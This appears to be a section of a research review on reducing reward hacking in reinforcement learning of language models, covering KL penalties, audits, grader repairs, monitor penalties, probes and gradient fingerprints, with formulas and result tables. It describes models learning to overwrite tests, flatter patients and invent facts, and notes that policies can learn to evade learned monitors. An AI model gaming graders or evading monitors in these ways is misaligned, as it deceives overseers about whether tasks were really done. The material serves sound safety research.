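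Restarting from a hacked checkpoint, as proposed earlier, would help test the interventions in the last row. A large KL penalty or a penalty on visited states should get such a policy to stop hacking. Filtering the fine-tuning data cannot, because it happens before reinforcement learning begins.

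## Interventions that change the reward or add correctness labels

A KL penalty does not distinguish an exploit from an unusual correct solution. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that even a complete record of a training run, with every prompt, response, reward and update, is not enough to identify which accepted responses are wrong. To target exploits reliably, a developer has to add information, for example by checking some responses, repairing the grader or penalizing exploits that a second system detects.

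### Why the training record is not enough

If a grader accepts two groups of responses, A and B, and rejects all others, it gives the same rewards whether A contains the correct responses and B the exploits, or the reverse. With the same random choices, training therefore samples the same responses, makes the same updates and leaves the same record in both cases.

A monitor that uses only this record gives the same output whether A or B contains the exploits, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. A controller that adjusts the updates has the same problem. It should make B rarer without making A rarer if B contains the exploits, and do the opposite if A contains them, but no update can do both. More data from the same grader does not help. The record would also be the same if A and B were both correct, so it cannot show whether there are any exploits.

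The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible labelling of the accepted responses, but a monitor may still work on a particular task. Someone who knows that overwriting the tests does not solve a LeetCode problem can exclude every labelling that marks such a response correct. A language model used as a judge can also supply such knowledge, though it may be wrong.

Moya and colleagues also work out what a KL penalty can guarantee without such knowledge. Suppose that a run starts at the reference policy, where the grader accepts a share V₀ of responses, and follows the exact gradient. The hack rate can then change by at most

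√((1 − V₀) / (2β))

With V₀ = 0.2 and β = 1, this is about 63 percentage points. Even a penalty strong enough to prevent most learning on hard problems therefore gives only a weak guarantee against hacking.

### Auditing some of the accepted responses

An audit reveals whether an accepted response is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to add a correction to each update. Let g be the direction in parameter space that raises the acceptance rate fastest, and h the direction that raises the hack rate fastest, each with a length equal to the rate of increase. The correction first removes the part of h that lies along g:

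h⊥ = h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) g

Training then moves in the direction g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction. Because h⊥ is perpendicular to g, the correction does not change how fast acceptance is growing at that moment. Every accepted response is either correct or an exploit, so any probability that the correction takes from exploits goes to correct responses. The hack rate falls if

λ‖h⊥‖² > g · h

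The left-hand side is how fast the correction lowers the hack rate, and the right-hand side is how fast ordinary training raises it. The theorem assumes that the grader accepts every correct response and that the audits cover every exploit the policy produces.

If the correction stays strong enough throughout a run, the upper bound on the hacked share approaches D/(4λκ). Here D is the greatest pressure toward exploits, as measured by the growth condition described earlier, and κ reflects how well the correction can separate exploits from acceptance in general. For example, with D = 0.2 and λκ = 1, the bound approaches 5%. Audits may therefore leave some hacking as long as the grader keeps rewarding it.

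The researchers tested the correction on the digit-replacement task, where ordinary GRPO ended with 99.4% of responses accepted and 2.2% correct. They audited a random sample of accepted responses, and the fewer they audited, the more weight they gave each exploit they found. The table shows the share of correct responses on test prompts after 20 rounds, averaged over five seeds. The starting policy gave correct responses 30.5% of the time and exploits 39.1% of the time.

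| Share of accepted responses audited | Correct, with the full correction | Correct, without removing the part along g |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 96.1% |

The success of full auditing in the first row is not surprising, because the developer knows the true reward of every accepted response and could simply train on it. The last row is more useful because it required only about 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. Removing the part along g helped early in training. After five rounds, correctness was 85.0%, instead of 65.6% with full auditing, but there was no clear difference by the end.

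Random selection gives every exploit a chance of being audited. In a bandit experiment, Moya and colleagues instead audited a fixed set of responses, and the final hack rate stayed high when this set contained few of the exploits.

Audits can also provide a learning signal when every solution in a GRPO group earns the same reward, because full auditing labels correct solutions and accepted exploits differently. If the whole group consists of exploits, they all get the same label and there is again no signal. Auditing may therefore fail to correct a policy that has stopped producing correct solutions.

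### Repairing the loophole

If a repair makes the grader reject an exploit, that exploit no longer earns reward. Training then moves toward the remaining policy with the highest reward, which may use a different exploit. In the second variant of the three-outcome model, an exploit that starts out one tenth as common as honest attempts catches up with them after about 3.5 units of training. If a developer closes this loophole but the grader still accepts another exploit that starts out one thousandth as common as honest attempts, the second exploit catches up after about 10.6 units. The repair triples the time hacking takes to catch up but doesn't change the endpoint.

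The repair changes the endpoint of this model only if the policy cannot reach another exploit that earns more reward than honest attempts. When an exploit and a correct solution earn the same reward, a delay may be enough to change the endpoint. Policies can move from one exploit to another, as most did in Lyu and colleagues' runs with two planted patterns, even though nobody had repaired the judge.

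Beigi and colleagues come closest to testing a repair during training. Complete tests reduced the hack rate from 40% to 3%, but at 40% most rollouts were still not exploits. No one seems to have published an experiment that repairs a grader after almost all rollouts have become exploits and then continues training.

Recovery could be slow in that case, because the policy may have become worse at the task, as Wu and Tang's models did. Their hacked Phi-4-mini had a solve rate of 1.2%, at which at most 18% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain a correct solution. At the 15.2% it reached without access to the tests, up to 93% would. In most of the other groups, every rollout would fail, and the policy would learn little about the task. But a single correct solution would now earn more than the exploits and receive a large positive advantage. Hacking would no longer be an attracting endpoint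 after the repair, although the policy could plateau for a long time before leaving it.

### Penalties for detected exploits

A developer who cannot close a loophole may still be able to detect its use and deduct reward. Wong and colleagues compared several monitors in the LeetCode environment, with ten seeds and 400 steps per set-up. Some penalties used the true labels, and others used simulated monitors that were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time, with random errors. The real monitors were a language-model judge and a probe, a small classifier applied to the trained model's internal activations. Each flagged response lost 3 points, as much as a response earns for passing the tests.

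With a 90% accurate monitor, an exploit earns an average reward of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time when hacking begins, so it earns an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 before any penalty. The monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, which lowers that average by 0.3 to about 1.25. Wong and colleagues give this estimate for the 90% monitor, and the same arithmetic gives the other rows of the table. For the real monitors, the calculation uses error rates measured on held-out responses before the penalized training.

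| Monitor | Exploits flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Value of an exploit | Value of an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Simulated, 50% accurate | 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| Probe trained on other tasks | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Judge (Qwen3 235B) | 67% | 4% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
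| Probe trained on this exploit | 92% | 6% | 0.74 | 1.38 |

Let J be the share of exploits flagged minus the share of honest attempts flagged, and s the honest solve rate. With this penalty, an honest attempt is worth more than an exploit if

J > 1 − s

At a solve rate of 35%, J must exceed 0.65. At the model's initial solve rate of 20%, J must exceed 0.8, so the 90% monitor only breaks even. Doubling the penalty halves the required J, and easier problems lower it by raising the solve rate. This threshold applies to a policy that cannot improve its honest attempts. If the policy can learn to solve every problem, honest solving becomes the better strategy whenever J is positive.

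More accurate simulated monitors led to less hacking and better task performance. With the judge and the probe trained on other tasks, the model still hacked in most runs. Performance with the judge ended slightly above the untrained model's but well below the level reached without the loophole. With the probe, it ended slightly below the untrained model's. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training.

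The judge looks better than the 70% monitor in the table, so the table does not explain this last result. A more likely explanation is that the simulated errors were random, so the policy could not make them more frequent by changing its responses. Policies can learn to evade a learned monitor, so its accuracy before training may be a poor guide to how well it will work. Another judge, GLM 5.1, had almost the same initial accuracy as Qwen3 235B (85.2% against 85.7%), but the policies trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

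The probe trained on this exploit worked much better. The researchers built it from the responses of three runs that had hacked. When they repeated those runs with the probe, none hacked, and the probe also suppressed hacking on seven new seeds. This method requires letting several runs hack first, and it may not help against an exploit that did not appear in those runs.

Stronger penalties generally suppressed hacking better, but they could also leave the policy giving almost no correct solutions. This happened in 40% of runs when the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and its maximum was twice the reward for passing the tests. The absence of exploits therefore doesn't show that training has ended in honest solving.

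### Dropping exploits instead of penalizing them

Wong and colleagues also tried removing flagged rollouts from the update, much as Modification-Considering Value Learning discards suspicious experiences in games. Even with the true labels, which identified every successful exploit, four of ten runs ended in hacking. The filter kept failed attempts to overwrite the tests and correct solutions that also overwrote them. Without a penalty, the model did not learn that overwriting the tests was unwanted.

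A short calculation shows how the filter can even favour this behaviour. Suppose almost all rollouts are ordinary attempts, with an average reward of 1.55. A few also overwrite the tests, always pass, and contain a correct solution just as often (35% of the time). When such a rollout's solution is correct, it gets a reward 1.95 above the average. When the solution is wrong, the filter drops the rollout instead of giving it a low reward. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, overwriting the tests therefore has an average advantage of

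0.35 × 1.95 ≈ 0.68

An ordinary attempt has an average advantage of about zero. Without the filter, the advantage of overwriting the tests would be 1.95, so the filter removes about two thirds of the incentive. A penalty of 3 based on the true labels would remove all of it, because a wrong solution would then earn 0.5 whether or not the policy overwrote the tests.

### Medical answers and biographies

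In two other environments, the researchers combined penalties or filtering with easier prompts and more sensitive monitors. In the medical chat environment, where the exploit is to agree with a patient's wrong suggestion, hacking fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Task performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe but did not fall with the judge.

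In the other environment, the model writes one-paragraph biographies and earns extra reward for including more facts, so it learns to invent them. Penalties from a more capable judge reduced hacking by 86 points over 200 steps, while the probe reduced it by only 9. With the judge, the reference text supported about 32% of the stated facts, up from 11% without a monitor but below the 49% reached after training with the ordinary reward.

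### Signals from inside the model

Wu and Tang reduce the reward of rollouts whose internal activations resemble those for taking shortcuts. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about situations other than coding, one describing a shortcut and the other an honest approach, and used 60 pairs to find the average difference in the model's activations. During training, they measure how far each rollout's activations lie in this direction and convert the result into z, the number of standard deviations above the group's average. For rollouts with a positive z, the better of their two versions changes the reward r to

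r′ = r · (1 − α / (1 + e^(−z)))

GRPO then computes the advantages from these new rewards. For an exploit with z = 1, the reward falls from 3.5 to 0.94 with α = 1 and to −1.62 with α = 2. An ordinary failure whose code compiles earns 0.5, provided its own z is not positive. The exploit therefore earns more than the failure with α = 1 but less with α = 2, which probably explains why raising α from 1 to 2 reduced Phi-4-mini's hack rate from 84.0% to 24.9%.

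The table shows results after 200 steps with α = 2. The researchers measured hack rates with access to the tests and solve rates without it.

| Model | Hack rate, no penalty | Hack rate, penalty | Solved, no penalty | Solved, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 24.9% | 1.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 18.1% | 11.5% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 24.5% |

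In the first two models, this worked better than a penalty from a language-model judge, which left hack rates of 31.6% and 23.6%. When there was no loophole, it changed solve rates by at most 0.2 points. But the remaining exploits could have been spreading or disappearing when the runs stopped. Since z is relative to the group, the penalty cannot favour honest solving when every rollout in a group is an exploit. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler.

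*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* uses gradients instead of activations. For each response, the researchers compute how a small set of added parameters would have to change to make that response more likely, then compress the result into a short vector called a fingerprint. They sort the fingerprints into two clusters and label each cluster by inspecting 16 of its responses. Detection works best before hacking dominates and deteriorates once more than about 90% of responses are exploits.

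One method suppresses hacking by stopping reinforcement learning early, collecting responses with accepted answers, removing those that look like exploits, and fine-tuning the model on the rest. The tests used mathematics problems whose prompts leak the answer and a similar set of coding problems. The table shows accuracy when the model cannot rely on the leak.

| Training | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
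| Reinforcement learning without the leak | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with the leak | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Early checkpoint | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuned on randomly chosen accepted responses | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuned on responses filtered by fingerprint | 37.1% | 23.3% |

In mathematics, most of the improvement over full reinforcement learning comes from stopping early, since the checkpoint already reached 30.5%. Filtering by fingerprint added 5.1 points over random selection in mathematics and 7.4 in code. The procedure replaces the rest of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, so it does not show where further reinforcement learning would lead. If the developer resumed reinforcement learning on the same prompts, using the leaked answer would earn reward again.

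### Which additions changed the endpoint

An intervention that prevents hacking from the start is weaker evidence that the endpoint has changed than one that makes a hacking policy honest. Only the first two rows of the table below involve policies that already hacked often.

| Addition | Exploits at the start | Exploits at the end | Length of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit correction | 39% of responses | 2% to 5% | 20 rounds |
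| Complete tests (Beigi and colleagues) | 40% | 3% | 80 steps |
| Penalty based on activations | Training began before successful hacking was common | 15% to 25% | 200 steps |
| Monitors in the LeetCode environment | Training began before hacking was common | From almost none to a majority, depending on the monitor | 400 steps |

The best evidence that an intervention changes where training ends up therefore comes from audits and complete tests, although both experiments were short. Accurate penalties should also change the endpoint, because they make honest solving earn more reward than the exploit, but Wong and colleagues extended only runs on easy problems beyond 400 steps. Hacking soon returned when Beigi and colleagues brought back the flawed tests, so the change lasts only as long as the correction does.
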